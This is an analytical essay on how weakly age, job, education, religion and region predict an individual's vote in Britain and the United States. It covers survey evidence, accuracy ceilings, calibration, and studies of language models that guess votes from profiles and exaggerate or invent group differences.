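Crulli and Emanuele tested whether the old divisions had disappeared, a single new one had replaced them, or several existed side by side. In spring 2024 they asked respondents about eight conflicts, including workers against employers, church against state, and supporters of a multicultural society against supporters of an ethnically homogeneous one. They counted a conflict as a cleavage if it mattered to most people on at least one side, and if the people on that side came disproportionately from the expected social group, shared an identity because of it, and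 considered a type of party credible.

Six of the eight conflicts passed. Church against state and town against country failed because neither side of either conflict had a party it trusted. Three of the six, those over immigration, gay and transgender rights, and the environment, overlapped so much that Crulli and Emanuele treat them as a single cultural cleavage. That left four cleavages: the cultural one, class, centre against periphery, and skilled against unskilled workers, although parties took up the last only weakly.

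Class was the division that people felt most strongly. Three quarters of respondents sided with workers against employers, and three quarters of that group identified with others on their side. This need not contradict the evidence that class voting has collapsed, because Crulli and Emanuele asked people which side they were on rather than inferring it from their jobs. Production workers made up 9.9% of those who sided with workers, close to their 9.5% share of the whole sample. Evidently, many people in other jobs, such as lawyers and teachers, also side with workers.

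A political division can be deep even when the facts an assistant is likely to learn about a user reveal little about which side the user is on. If a bus driver told an assistant that she was on the side of working people, that would be real evidence about her politics. Her job alone is much weaker evidence of the same attitude. Education was only a slightly better guide in the survey, where graduates made up 35% of those who favoured a multicultural society and 32% of the whole sample.

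### What each cue is worth

The value of a cue depends on the country and on which party the guess is about.

| Cue | Britain | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Almost no help with Labour; routine work makes support for Reform about twice as likely as professional work does | Weak for the old labour parties of Germany and Norway; no clear trend in the United States up to 2012 |
| Education | The strongest single clue to Reform | Growing in Western Europe, mainly for smaller parties; strong among White Americans |
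| Age | Strong for the Conservatives and the Greens | Not compared in the cross-national studies above |
| Religion | Weak among Christians; stronger for minority religions | Much reduced in Switzerland and the Netherlands; in the United States it depends on the church |
| Region | Decisive for the Scottish National Party; ambiguous for former mining towns | Strong in eastern Germany, Catalonia and the Basque Country |

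The 2025 figures give weak and conflicting evidence about how the retired driver votes. Among people with routine or semi-routine jobs, Reform led Labour by 33% to 25%. Among people aged 55 and over, it led by 27% to 26%, effectively a tie. Being a woman makes her less likely to support Reform. If she left school before taking A-levels, her education is the strongest clue, but it still implies only a 40% chance that she supports Reform.

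If a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, a guess must be right more than half the time to be worth acting on. No party won more than half of any age group, class or education level in either British survey. The American figure of 64% would meet that threshold, but not the 67% needed when the harm is twice the benefit. Several traits together might predict a vote better than any one alone, but in Britain a single cue doesn't justify treating a user as a supporter of any party.

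## How much a full demographic profile reveals about one person's vote

By the end of a long conversation with the retired driver, an assistant may know her age, sex, job, education, religion and town, each a weak cue to her politics on its own. Political scientists have tested how well such cues work in combination by giving statistical models people's background details from surveys and counting how often the models pick the right party. In the United States, where nearly everyone chooses between two parties, the models are right about two times in three.

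### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose an electorate has two parties and two groups of equal size. One group votes 60% for Party A and 40% for Party B, and the other does the reverse. This 20-point gap would get plenty of attention after an election, but someone who knows every voter's group and always guesses that group's preferred party will still be wrong about 40% of voters.

No cleverer method can do better with the same information. The members of a group all look alike to the guesser, so the best strategy is to name the group's most popular party every time, and everyone who voted for another party is then a mistake. Let *n* be the share of voters who have a given profile, and *p* the share of those people who vote for its most popular party. The highest possible accuracy is the average of *p* over all profiles, with larger profiles counting for more:

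ceiling = (*n*₁ × *p*₁) + (*n*₂ × *p*₂) + (*n*₃ × *p*₃) + …

For the two groups above, this gives (0.5 × 0.60) + (0.5 × 0.60) = 60%. Without the cue, the guesser would be right half the time, so the 20-point gap adds ten points of accuracy.

The ceiling on accuracy is usually lower where there are more parties. If a group's votes split 35%, 25%, 20%, 12% and 8% between five parties, even someone who knows those shares exactly can guess a member's vote correctly only 35% of the time. In 2025, Labour had the support of 35% of British graduates who supported a party. An assistant that treated all of them as Labour supporters would be wrong about 65% of them. If it instead gave each a 35% chance of supporting Labour, it could be calibrated, but it would have little reason to act on the guess.

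As the example of the imaginary Mass-goers showed, an extra cue raises accuracy only if it changes the best guess for some people. Suppose 1,000 voters split 60 to 40 for Party A, and the guesser then learns which half of them are religious. If the religious half splits 80 to 20 for Party A and the other half splits 60 to 40 for Party B, the best guess for the second half becomes Party B, and the highest possible accuracy rises from 60% to 70%.

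Adding cues can never lower the maximum possible accuracy of a prediction, but it makes that maximum harder to reach. Seven age bands, two sexes, four ethnic groups, three levels of education and three of income make 504 profiles, so a survey of 1,000 voters averages about two people per profile. A model therefore has to rely mostly on people who only partly match a profile to estimate how people with that profile vote.

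Election maps can make demographics look more decisive than they are. Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025), in *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, fitted similar models to American counties and to individual voters. For the 2020 election, the county model implied that changing the adult population from all high-school graduates to all college graduates would cut the Republican share of the vote by 73 points, compared with 22 points in the individual model. Inferring individual behaviour from differences between places is known as the ecological fallacy. A language model trained on a lot of text about how places vote could make the same mistake about a user who mentions her town.

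### What American surveys show

In *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, Kim and Zilinsky (2022) measured how well demographic traits predict votes. They used data from the American National Election Studies, a national survey, from 1952 to 2020, on people who said they had voted for the Democratic or Republican candidate for president. For each election, they fitted a model to 80% of these voters and used it to predict how the other 20% had voted. The share of these predictions that were correct is the out-of-sample accuracy. Testing the model on the same voters it was fitted to would overstate its accuracy, because a model can pick up quirks of its sample.

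They compared two methods. Logistic regression gives each trait a weight, adds up a person's weights and converts the total into a probability. A random forest combines many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are White and then whether they have a degree. Each tree uses a random selection of respondents and traits, so the trees don't all make the same errors. A random forest can find traits that matter only in combination more easily than logistic regression can.

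The random forests predicted 63.9% of votes correctly on average from age, sex, race, education and income, and logistic regression predicted 64.5%. When Kim and Zilinsky added religion, churchgoing, region, type of area, marital status, employment and home ownership, accuracy rose to 67.4% for the forests and 66.8% for logistic regression. Two quite different methods gave similar results, so the limit on accuracy probably comes mostly from the traits and not the choice of method.

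Kim and Zilinsky point out that a coin toss's 50% accuracy is too low a baseline when an election is one-sided. In 1972 Richard Nixon won about 62% of the two-party vote, so anyone who guessed Nixon every time would have done nearly as well as the average five-trait model. According to official results, the more popular candidate's share averaged about 54% over the 18 elections. Compared with always guessing that candidate, the five traits added about ten percentage points of accuracy and the longer list about 13. In 2020, when Joe Biden won about 52% of the two-party vote, the best demographic model misclassified 34% of voters.

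Accuracy was low throughout the period, and Kim and Zilinsky found no significant trend between 1952 and 2020 with either method or either list of traits. An American's whole profile therefore did not lose predictive value the way a manual job did in Britain, where it was once a good clue to a Labour vote and no longer is. Kim and Zilinsky suggest that opposing changes may have cancelled each other out. Between 2012 and 2020, for example, American voters seem to have become more divided by education and less divided by race.

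One of their measures did improve, by about 0.002 a year. It can be read as the chance that a model gives a random Republican voter a higher probability of voting Republican than it gives a random Democratic voter. So the models became better at ranking voters by how likely they were to vote Republican, but they did not name the right candidate significantly more often.

An American who tells an assistant "I'm a Republican" reveals more about her vote than her age, sex, race, education, income and church could together. When Kim and Zilinsky added party identification to the five traits, accuracy never exceeded 85% before 1992, but it has generally been at least 90% since 1996. Adding opinions on political issues then raised accuracy by only half a point on average. According to Pew Research Center's *Behind Trump’s 2024 Victory, a More Racially and Ethnically Diverse Voter Coalition* (2025),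 95% of Republicans and 95% of Democrats who voted in the 2024 presidential election chose their own party's candidate.

All these figures concern the easiest version of the task, a choice between two parties among people who voted. When Kim and Zilinsky predicted whether someone was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent, the random forests were right 56% of the time, and accuracy fell to 25% on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. An assistant that records a user as a "strong Democrat" from demographics alone is attempting the seven-point prediction.

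Many of an assistant's users don't vote. Pew Research Center (2025) checked its survey answers against official turnout records for the elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024. Of citizens old enough to have voted in all three, 41% did so and 26% voted in none. Other users haven't yet decided how to vote, so no profile can reveal their choice. *Midterm voting preferences by race and ethnicity, age, and other demographics* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 20% of registered voters were unsure how they would vote for Congress or preferred a candidate from outside the two main parties. Among those under 30, the share was 29%.

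### Opinions are a better guide than background in Britain

In a preprint, Swatton (2025) used the British Election Study to compare models that predicted people's votes from demographics with models that predicted them from ideology, meaning attitudes to income redistribution and the European Union. The demographic models did little better than assuming that everyone voted for the largest party. The ideological models did somewhat better, and predicted almost as well as models that used people's past votes and constituencies.

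If one party leads in most demographic profiles, a model will predict that party for almost everyone, and its accuracy will be close to the party's share of the vote. Swatton found that the accuracy of the demographic models roughly followed the largest party's vote share. The ideological models could usually tell supporters of the two largest parties apart, so those parties' combined vote share limited the models' accuracy.

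Supporters of smaller parties were hard to identify even from their opinions. Among people with similar views, supporters of a main party usually outnumbered them, so the main party was the better guess. Knowing the constituency helped identify supporters of the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish and Welsh nationalists, but it didn't help enough with even smaller parties.

Swatton repeated the comparison in 15 countries using the European Election Study and describes ideology's advantage over demographics as general. The evidence from these countries is weaker than the evidence from Britain, because the margins of error of the two kinds of model overlapped in every country.

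If the driver told an assistant that the rich should pay more tax and that Britain was right to leave the European Union, those opinions would probably be better evidence of her vote than her job, church and town, but she would also have brought up politics herself.

### Groups that mostly vote one way

The average accuracy is 64% or 67%, but some groups' votes are much easier to predict. In 2024, 83% of Black voters chose Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, and 81% of White evangelical Protestants chose Donald Trump, according to Pew Research Center. In 2026, about nine in ten Black voters supported Democrats for the House of Representatives, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats won back support from five key groups that shifted toward Trump* (2026). White evangelicals voted Republican by 82% to 16%, according to Mesa's *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in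 six charts* (2026).

Groups like these account for many of a demographic model's correct predictions. If they make up three in ten voters, and a model correctly predicts 85% of their votes but 67% of all votes, then it correctly predicts only 59% of the rest. So for most Americans, a guess based on a full profile is less reliable than the model's overall accuracy suggests.

The strongest cues come close to the 80% threshold that applies when a wrong guess does four times as much harm as a right one does good. In 2024, a guess that a Black voter chose Harris would have met the threshold, and a guess that a White evangelical chose Trump would have barely met it. But 21% of Black men voted for Trump, compared with 10% of Black women, so a guess that a Black man chose Harris would not have met it.

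These percentages also apply only to people who voted. In the July 2026 survey by Daniller and colleagues, 68% of Black registered voters said they would vote for a Democrat and 8% for a Republican. The remaining quarter were unsure or preferred someone else. An assistant talking to a Black user that month would have had good reason to think the user was unlikely to vote Republican, but much less reason to assume they would vote Democratic.

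An assistant also may not know that a user belongs to one of these groups. To use the figure for White evangelicals, it has to know the user's race and kind of church, and a mention of Bible study reveals neither. Demographic guesses are most accurate when they rely on race and religion, where the moral objections to guessing are also strongest. If a developer let an assistant guess only when it was very confident, it would guess mainly about Black and evangelical users.

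### How quickly group patterns change

Kim and Zilinsky trained each model on some voters and tested it on others from the same election. A forecaster, or an assistant that learned about past elections, has to assume that groups will keep voting as they did before.

Calvo and colleagues tested that assumption on presidential elections from 1952 to 2020. They imagined a forecaster who learns from one election how votes depend on age, sex, race, income, education and population density, then uses this to predict the national results of later elections. The forecaster knows exactly who will turn out and how the population will change, so the predictions can be wrong only if people with given traits change how they vote.

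Even so, the forecasts were poor. For the next election, their typical error was about as large as the error from assuming the last result would repeat, and 22% larger than the error from predicting a tie every time. Forecasting further ahead didn't help. Adding more traits did improve the fit to individual votes within a single election. Compared with giving every voter the same probability, the simple model reduced the error by 7% and the richest model by 18%. But the richer models forecast later elections no better.

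Another of their results is more relevant to an assistant, because a national forecast can fail even if most guesses about individuals are reasonable. They estimated each voter's probability of voting Republican from the patterns of one election, then from the patterns of another. The correlation between the two estimates was 0.82 for consecutive elections and 0.72 for those five elections apart (20 years). With the longer list of traits, the correlations were lower, at 0.77 and 0.67, so a detailed profile went out of date more than a simple one. The correlations also don't capture any change that moves everyone towards the same party, so they understate how much a guesser would have to update.

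Calvo and colleagues attribute some of this instability to the parties. After losing the 2012 presidential election, the Republican party published a plan to win over minority voters, particularly Latino voters, because it expected their numbers to grow. Parties see the same statistics as everyone else, and how they respond partly shapes group loyalties.

The November 2026 American midterm elections show how much can change in two years. The table gives each group's lead for one party in votes for the House of Representatives, from the figures in Mesa.

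| Group | 2024 | 2026 | Movement towards Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino men | Republican by 8 | Democratic by 19 | 27 points |
| Catholics | Republican by 21 | Democratic by 1 | 22 points |
| White women | Republican by 11 | Democratic by 6 | 17 points |
| Men under 30 | Democratic by 3 | Democratic by 35 | 32 points |
| Voters without a college degree | Republican by 13 | Republican by 2 | 11 points |
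| College graduates | Democratic by 11 | Democratic by 28 | 17 points |

The best guess about how Latino men, Catholics and White women vote changed from Republican to Democratic. But the Democrats' lead fell from 50 points to 37 among Jewish voters and from 16 to 10 among Latinos aged 65 and over. The margin among White evangelicals changed by only 4 points.

These movements are estimates, as Mesa warns. The 2024 figures come from an exit poll and the 2026 figures from the AP Voter Poll, which uses different methods, and fewer people usually vote in midterms than in presidential elections. For some groups, the size of the movement depends heavily on which survey is used. Pew Research Center estimated that Catholics voted for Trump by 12 points in 2024, while the exit poll for the House showed a 21-point Republican lead among them. Measured from Pew's figure, the movement among Catholics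 would be 13 points instead of 22. For voters without a degree, the two surveys show similar leads of 14 and 13 points, so the estimated fall to 2 points is more reliable.

Part of the change also came from who turned out. Trump won the popular vote in 2024, but among people who voted in 2026, 49% said they had backed Harris and 44% said they had backed Trump. Of those who had backed Trump, 91% voted for a Republican again. Turnout had earlier worked in Trump's favor. Pew found that his gains among Black and Hispanic voters between 2020 and 2024 came mainly from changes in who voted. The groups moved a long way, but most people who voted both times stayed with their party. If a user says she voted for Trump in 2024, that is still good evidence of her politics in 2026, even if most of her demographic group has moved to the Democrats.

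A cue can also become less useful while the gap it describes gets wider, as happened with education. The difference between graduates and everyone else grew from 24 points in 2024 to 30 in 2026. Suppose graduates made up 41% of voters both times, as Pew found for 2024, and 2% of each group voted for other candidates. In 2024, guessing Republican for everyone would have been right about 51% of the time, and using education would have raised this to about 55%. In 2026, guessing Democratic for everyone would have been right about 54% of the time, and using education would again have given about 55%. Education added more than four points of accuracy in 2024 but only about one in 2026, because voters without degrees had become almost evenly divided.

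### What old training text does to a guess

Unless a language model searches for newer information, its guesses about voters reflect elections held before its training data ends. Training data ending in 2025 would have included a great deal about Latino men moving to the Republicans. If a model trained on it had guessed that every Latino man who voted in November 2026 chose a Republican, it would have been right only about four times in ten.

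When the best guess stays the same, old text hurts accuracy less but still makes a model too confident. White American women without a degree, who share some of the driver's traits, voted Republican by 30 points in 2024 and by 16 points in 2026. "Republican" was the better guess both times, but its chance of being right fell from about 64% to about 57%. A model that still put the chance at 64% would be badly calibrated, although its answers would not show this.

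Old training text may also mislead a model about British voters. Much of what people have written about miners, bus drivers and trade unions dates from when manual workers mostly voted Labour, and a model could learn that association more strongly than the one in recent surveys, where Reform leads among people in routine jobs. Whether this happens depends on how developers select and weight the text, and on how much of it covers recent elections.

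Calculation can't easily correct for the age of the data. Calvo and colleagues found that averaging the patterns of several past elections improved their forecasts slightly at best, and that assuming recent trends would continue made them worse. An assistant that had noticed Latino voters moving towards Trump in 2020 and 2024, and expected them to move further in 2026, would have made its already inaccurate guess less accurate.

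Searching for current figures is more promising. If the driver asked how people like her vote, an assistant could look up the latest survey and give its date. But a guess that forms in a model's activations while it answers a question about the minimum wage involves no search, so it depends on what the model learned in training. Retraining on newer text would help only until the groups' voting shifted again. Brandon Rottinghaus, a political scientist quoted by Mesa, expects the Latino swing back to the Democrats to be temporary unless the party delivers policies that help those voters.

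A developer can at least compare a party's lead within a group with the size of recent swings. White evangelicals favoured the Republicans by 66 points in 2026, so a swing as large as the one among Latino men would not change the best guess about their vote. Few other groups favour one party by so much. Reform and Labour were almost tied among older British people in 2025, so a very small change since then would reverse the best guess about the driver's age group.

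## How well people and language models guess a vote from a profile

A demographic profile limits how often anyone can guess a person's vote correctly, and real guessers usually fall short of that limit. Titelman and Lauderdale tested British adults in *Can citizens guess how other citizens voted based on demographic characteristics?* In June 2019 they showed about 1,700 people three profiles each of real British Election Study respondents. Each profile listed ten traits, such as age, income, religion and region. Participants moved a slider to show how likely the person was to have voted Conservative rather than Labour in the 2017 general election. Another group of about 1,700 guessed whether people had voted Leave or Remain in the 2016 referendum.

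On average, participants put the chance of a Conservative vote at 49.8%, close to the 51.5% of people in the profiles who had voted Conservative. They also knew which party nearly every trait was associated with. The one exception was a university degree in 2017, which they took as a sign of a Conservative vote when it was a sign of a Labour one. Graduates used to lean Conservative, so participants may have been relying on an old pattern, as a language model with old training text might. They also underestimated how far age divided the two parties' voters. Overall, they were more likely to understate a difference between groups than to exaggerate it.

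Individual guesses were much worse. On average, participants put the chance of a Conservative vote at 53% for people who had voted Conservative and 47% for people who had voted Labour, so they could barely tell the two groups apart. If each answer is counted as a guess for one side or the other, participants were right 56% of the time in both experiments. With the same information, a statistical model fitted to the survey was right about 60% of the time on party and 63% on the referendum. Participants' guesses also tilted toward their own side. Leave voters put the average chance of a Leave vote at 59.3%, while Remain voters put it at 54.5%.

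Carlson and Hill ran a similar experiment on the 2016 American presidential election in *How Accurate Are Beliefs About the Politics of Others?*, but revealed facts about each voter one at a time. Participants overestimated support for Donald Trump by only 2.3 points on average. Learning a voter's party brought their guesses 30 points closer to the truth. Learning that the voter was Black or Hispanic, a very strong demographic cue, brought them 20 to 25 points closer, and learning what the voter saw as the country's most important problem helped nearly as much, bringing them about 20 points closer.

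### The price of overconfidence

Many of the British participants pushed the slider all the way to 0% or 100%, although the instructions explained that this meant being absolutely sure. Simple accuracy doesn't penalise them for this, because a guess of 51% and a guess of 100% count the same. The Brier score does. Let *f* be the probability that someone gives to an outcome, and let *o* be 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Then:

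Brier score = average of (*f* − *o*)²

A perfect guesser scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The table uses a hypothetical group of 100 people who share the retired driver's profile, 60 of whom voted Labour and 40 Conservative. It shows how four guessers would score if each gave a single answer for all 100.

| Stated chance of Labour | Score for each Labour voter | Score for each Conservative voter | Brier score |
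|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The guessers who put the chance of a Labour vote at 60%, 90% and 100% were each right 60 times out of 100. But only the one who said 60% scored better than the guesser who favoured neither party.

Titelman and Lauderdale's participants scored 0.291 on party and 0.302 on the referendum (lower is better), worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by leaving every slider at 50%. They knew something about how people vote, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. An assistant that was similarly overconfident would adapt its answers too often.

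### Guessing a vote and picturing a party

Research on how Americans picture the two main parties has found much larger errors. Ahler and Sood (2017), in *The Parties in our Heads*, asked 1,000 Americans what share of each party's supporters belonged to certain groups. On average, respondents thought 38% of Republicans earned over $250,000 a year, when about 2% did. They thought 32% of Democrats were gay, lesbian or bisexual, when about 6% were, and that 39% were union members, when about 11% were. The errors were smaller for groups that make up a large part of a party. Respondents thought 42% of Republicans were evangelicals, when 34% were.

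The contrast with the British results comes partly from the question. Ahler and Sood asked how many of a party's supporters belong to a group, whereas Titelman and Lauderdale asked how someone with certain traits votes. A person can be right about the second and badly wrong about the first. For example, if union members are 8% of the public and 1.3 times as common among Democrats, they make up about 10% of Democrats. Someone who knows the factor of 1.3 but thinks that 30% of the public belongs to a union will estimate 39%, yet could still make a good guess about how one union member votes.

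Misjudging the size of groups can't be the whole explanation, though, because respondents remained far off when Ahler and Sood told them the groups' real share of the population. Ahler and Sood think people picture a party through the traits that set it apart, even when those traits are rare. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this tendency with red hair. Only about 10% of people of Irish descent have it, but fewer than 2% of people worldwide do, so people think of it as typically Irish.

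Titelman and Lauderdale suggest that a full profile limits this tendency. Someone who sees only "union member" can rely too heavily on the stereotype, but someone who also sees an age, an income and a religion would have to ignore those to give union membership too much weight. Differences between Britain and the United States may also matter, and Titelman and Lauderdale recommend asking the same people both questions to find out.

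In one experiment, the Americans most interested in political news had the most distorted pictures of the parties, but in the other, the Britons who paid most attention to politics made better guesses about individuals. People may learn both real patterns and caricatures from political coverage. Language models learn from much of the same coverage, so they could pick up either.

### Asking a model to play the voter

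Silicon sampling means asking a language model to answer surveys as people with given demographic profiles would. The name comes from *Out of One, Many*, a 2023 paper in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 short life stories built from the details of real American survey respondents. In aggregate, the model's answers closely matched those of the respondents. Researchers and companies hoped the method would save money on surveys. It can also show how well a model guesses someone's politics when it is given a profile and told to guess, which is easier than picking up cues in conversation.

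In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on profiles of 7,530 respondents to the American National Election Studies, which included party and ideology. In 2023 they had the model answer as each respondent and rate feelings towards political and social groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Its average ratings were close to the respondents' own, but its answers varied less than theirs and overstated the hostility between Democrats and Republicans.

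They also estimated how much each trait changed the ratings when the other traits stayed the same. In 48% of cases, the estimate from the model's answers differed significantly from the estimate for real people. In about a third of those cases, a trait linked to warmer feelings among real people was linked to colder ones in the model's answers, or the reverse. After OpenAI updated the model, the same prompt produced a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than it had in April.

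Votes are harder to guess in countries with several large parties. Von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, asked GPT-3.5 how respondents to a survey on the 2017 German election had voted. Its guesses were inaccurate and biased towards the Greens and the Left party, even though the profiles included party attachments and opinions on issues such as immigration. The model captured the tendencies of typical groups, such as committed party supporters, but missed much of what influenced other individuals' votes. Von der Heyde and colleagues point out that English dominates training text and that many Germans choose a party tactically, late in the campaign, without writing about it online.

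More recent models have guessed Americans' votes more accurately, but from profiles that included political views. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B the profiles of Americans who had voted for a main-party candidate in 2012, 2016 or 2020. For 2020, both models named the right candidate about 85% of the time, compared with 64% for Kim and Zilinsky's models, which used five demographic traits. The newer profiles also included how liberal or conservative each voter claimed to be. That probably accounts for most of the difference, so the 85% figure is weak evidence of how well models can guess a vote from age, job and church.

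A fairer test compares a model with a simple alternative that has the same information. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on questions about attitudes, against a lookup table that returns the most common answer among real people with a given profile. On American questions, the lookup table was right 58.9% of the time, and the best of the four models only matched it. An ordinary regression reached 62.2%. On questions about values in 63 countries, the lookup table was right 38.8% of the time and the models between 17% and 28%. Models may know more about votes than about attitudes, because journalists discuss votes constantly.

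Language models also came fairly close to ordinary statistical methods in Taiwan. Ku (2026), in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, tested three open models on a 2024 election survey. They matched respondents' answers to unfamiliar questions 52% of the time, within six percentage points of a random forest trained on people from the same population. Accuracy was 67% for attitudes to the parties but only 23% for views on sovereignty, so a model that can guess someone's party may still guess poorly at that person's opinion on a particular issue.

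### How bad guesses can produce a good total

In a two-party election, wrong guesses in one direction cancel wrong guesses in the other. Suppose 500 people vote for Party A and 500 for Party B, and a model gets 200 of each wrong. It is right about only 60% of voters, but it still predicts a 500–500 result. Let *m* be the number of Party A voters that the model gives to Party B, *k* the number of Party B voters that it gives to Party A, and *N* the number of voters. Then:

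share of wrong guesses = (*m* + *k*) ÷ *N*

error in the total = (*m* − *k*) ÷ *N*, ignoring the sign

A model that guesses more individual votes correctly can therefore predict the overall result less accurately. If a second model wrongly assigns 250 Party A voters to Party B and 50 Party B voters to Party A, it guesses 70% of votes correctly but predicts 30% for Party A instead of the actual 50%.

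Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, relied on this cancelling. They gave four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the profiles of 3,880 Czechs, with eight demographic traits plus each person's interest in politics and view of their own living standard. The models estimated each person's chance of voting in the 2021 parliamentary election and of choosing each party. Adding up these probabilities gave party totals that were off by about 2.5 percentage points on average for the best models, roughly as good as late opinion polls.

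Neruda and colleagues do not report how many individual votes the models got right, and they say they don't assume the models are accurate about individuals. They cite benchmarks in which language models matched only 30% to 40% of individual answers to sociological surveys. A model's total can be exactly right even when its guesses contain no information about individuals, for example if it gives every Czech the national result as their probabilities of choosing each party.

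The models might have remembered the national result, since the election took place well before their training data ended. When Neruda and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for the result, its answer was off by half a point on average, much closer than the totals built from profiles. But the profiles did affect the guesses. The models linked parties that draw on similar voters, such as ANO and the far-right SPD, and predicted different results for different regions. This is good evidence that they had learned real patterns among Czech voters, but it doesn't show how often they would guess one person's vote correctly.

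A model's errors may cancel out across a country but not within a group. Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, found in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* that model-generated answers on Trump's approval rating were off by about 4 points overall and more than 10 points within subgroups. Qi and colleagues found the same problem with votes. The table compares the Democratic share in Claude Sonnet 4.6's guesses with the actual share among the same voters. A minus sign means Claude guessed too few Democrats.

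| Election | Size of error, all voters | Men | Women | People with at most a high-school education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.6 points | −8.5 | +3.3 | −4.7 |
| 2016 | 0.1 points | −9.4 | +8.6 | −7.6 |
| 2020 | 3.1 points | −10.6 | +3.5 | −10.8 |

For 2016, Claude labeled too many men Republicans and too many women Democrats, and these errors offset each other, so its national total was almost perfect. That would satisfy a pollster who wanted only the national figure. But an assistant always deals with one person, so a wrong guess about a user isn't offset by an opposite error about someone else.

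### Exaggeration, lost variety and invented differences

"Stereotyping" can mean several different errors, which need separate measures. A model can exaggerate a group's real tendency, ignore the variety within the group, or assume a tendency that doesn't exist.

**Exaggerating a real tendency.** Qi and colleagues measure this with gap amplification, which for two groups is:

gap amplification = predicted gap between the groups ÷ real gap

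A value of 1 means the model reproduces the real difference, and 2 means it doubles it. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 saw a full profile from 2020, the value was 1.10 for race, 1.34 for education and 3.58 for sex. When it saw only a voter's sex, it always predicted that men would vote for one candidate and women for the other. The real gap between men and women was about 5.5 points, so the gap Claude predicted was about 18 times too large.

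That last figure makes Claude look worse than it should. If 52% of men voted for one party and 52% of women for the other, a guesser who knew these figures and had to name one party for each person would also assign all the men to the first party and all the women to the second. Always naming the most likely answer exaggerates the difference between two groups whose majorities favour different parties, even if the guesser's beliefs are calibrated. If both majorities favour the same party, it hides the difference instead. Everyone in a group gets the same answer, which may be why Ku found that answers varied too little in conventional statistical models as well as in language models.

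Having to choose one answer explains only part of the exaggeration. When Qi and colleagues removed sex from the full profiles, the predicted gap between men and women fell from 3.6 to 1.3 times the real one, and accuracy did not fall significantly. Claude had evidently been giving sex too much weight. Chen and colleagues also found exaggerated differences when they asked models for the probability of every answer instead of a single choice.

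Jeoung and colleagues measured exaggeration in a different setting, by asking models where the American parties stood on issues such as health insurance. Their formula, rearranged, is:

predicted Republican position = real Republican average + γ × (real Republican average − real Democratic average)

If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point scale and Democrats average 3, a model that puts Republicans at 6 has a γ of 0.5, because the extra point is half the real gap between the parties. Models including GPT-4 and Gemini Pro often exaggerated the parties' positions more than human survey respondents did. An assistant could therefore guess a user's party correctly and still overestimate how extreme the user's opinion on health insurance is.

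A model can get a group's average right but make its members' answers too similar. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how much more warmly partisans felt towards their own party than towards the other. The standard deviation, which shows how widely answers spread around the average, was 31.4 points among real people but 16.1 in GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers, about half as much.

A simple measure of how much votes vary within a group is the chance that two random members chose different parties. If a share *p* votes for one party and the rest vote for the other, that chance is 2 × *p* × (1 − *p*). In a group that splits 60–40, it is 48%. If a model predicts that everyone in the group votes for the larger party, the chance is zero among its predicted votes.

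Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, attribute this loss of variety partly to training, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text. In 2023 they compared written answers from GPT-4 and three other models with those of 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. They measured variety in several ways, such as the number of different positions that members of a group took. The models' answers varied less than people's, and they sometimes described a group as outsiders imagine it. For example, when GPT-4 was asked about immigration while playing someone with impaired vision, it mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

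Wang and colleagues attribute this second problem to how rarely online text identifies its author's demographics. When a sentence mentions "a Catholic woman", the writer may well be someone else. A model could therefore have read a lot about women like the retired driver but little written by them.

To measure how often a model assumes a tendency that doesn't exist, Chen and colleagues count the comparisons in which groups of real people differ by no more than 10 percentage points but the model makes them differ by at least 25. On questions about values, this happened in up to 41% of comparisons. Gap amplification is a poor measure of this fault because dividing by a real gap close to zero gives a huge or meaningless number.

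Some of their American results show nearly the same fault. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. If the driver told an assistant she was on the left, that would be almost no evidence about whether she trusted her bank. An assistant that warned her about bankers' greed for that reason would be responding to a difference that mostly doesn't exist among real people.

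These faults most harm people whose traits seem to suggest conflicting politics. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models on 30 policy questions and found that the models relied heavily on a person's party and used other traits much less accurately. The models performed substantially worse on uncommon groups, such as Black Republicans. An assistant that guessed from averages would also tend to misjudge a trade unionist who votes Conservative, or a Catholic who supports abortion rights.

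### Attempts to correct the guesses

Asking a model to repeat a guess helps only if its errors are random. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same vote on all five attempts for more than 99% of the voters, but it was wrong about roughly 15% of them in 2020. Its consistency was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. If an assistant guessed "Labour" five times for the driver, that would not show that she almost certainly votes Labour.

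Telling a model to be fair can make its guesses less accurate. Qi and colleagues instructed Claude to avoid under-representing the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. In the 2020 data, its guesses made Native American voters 12 points too Democratic without the instruction and 26 points too Democratic with it. The sample included only 89 Native Americans, so exact figures are uncertain, but the largest error for any racial group also more than doubled in the 2012 data. The instruction implies that people of the same race share a political preference, which is the stereotype it was supposed to correct.

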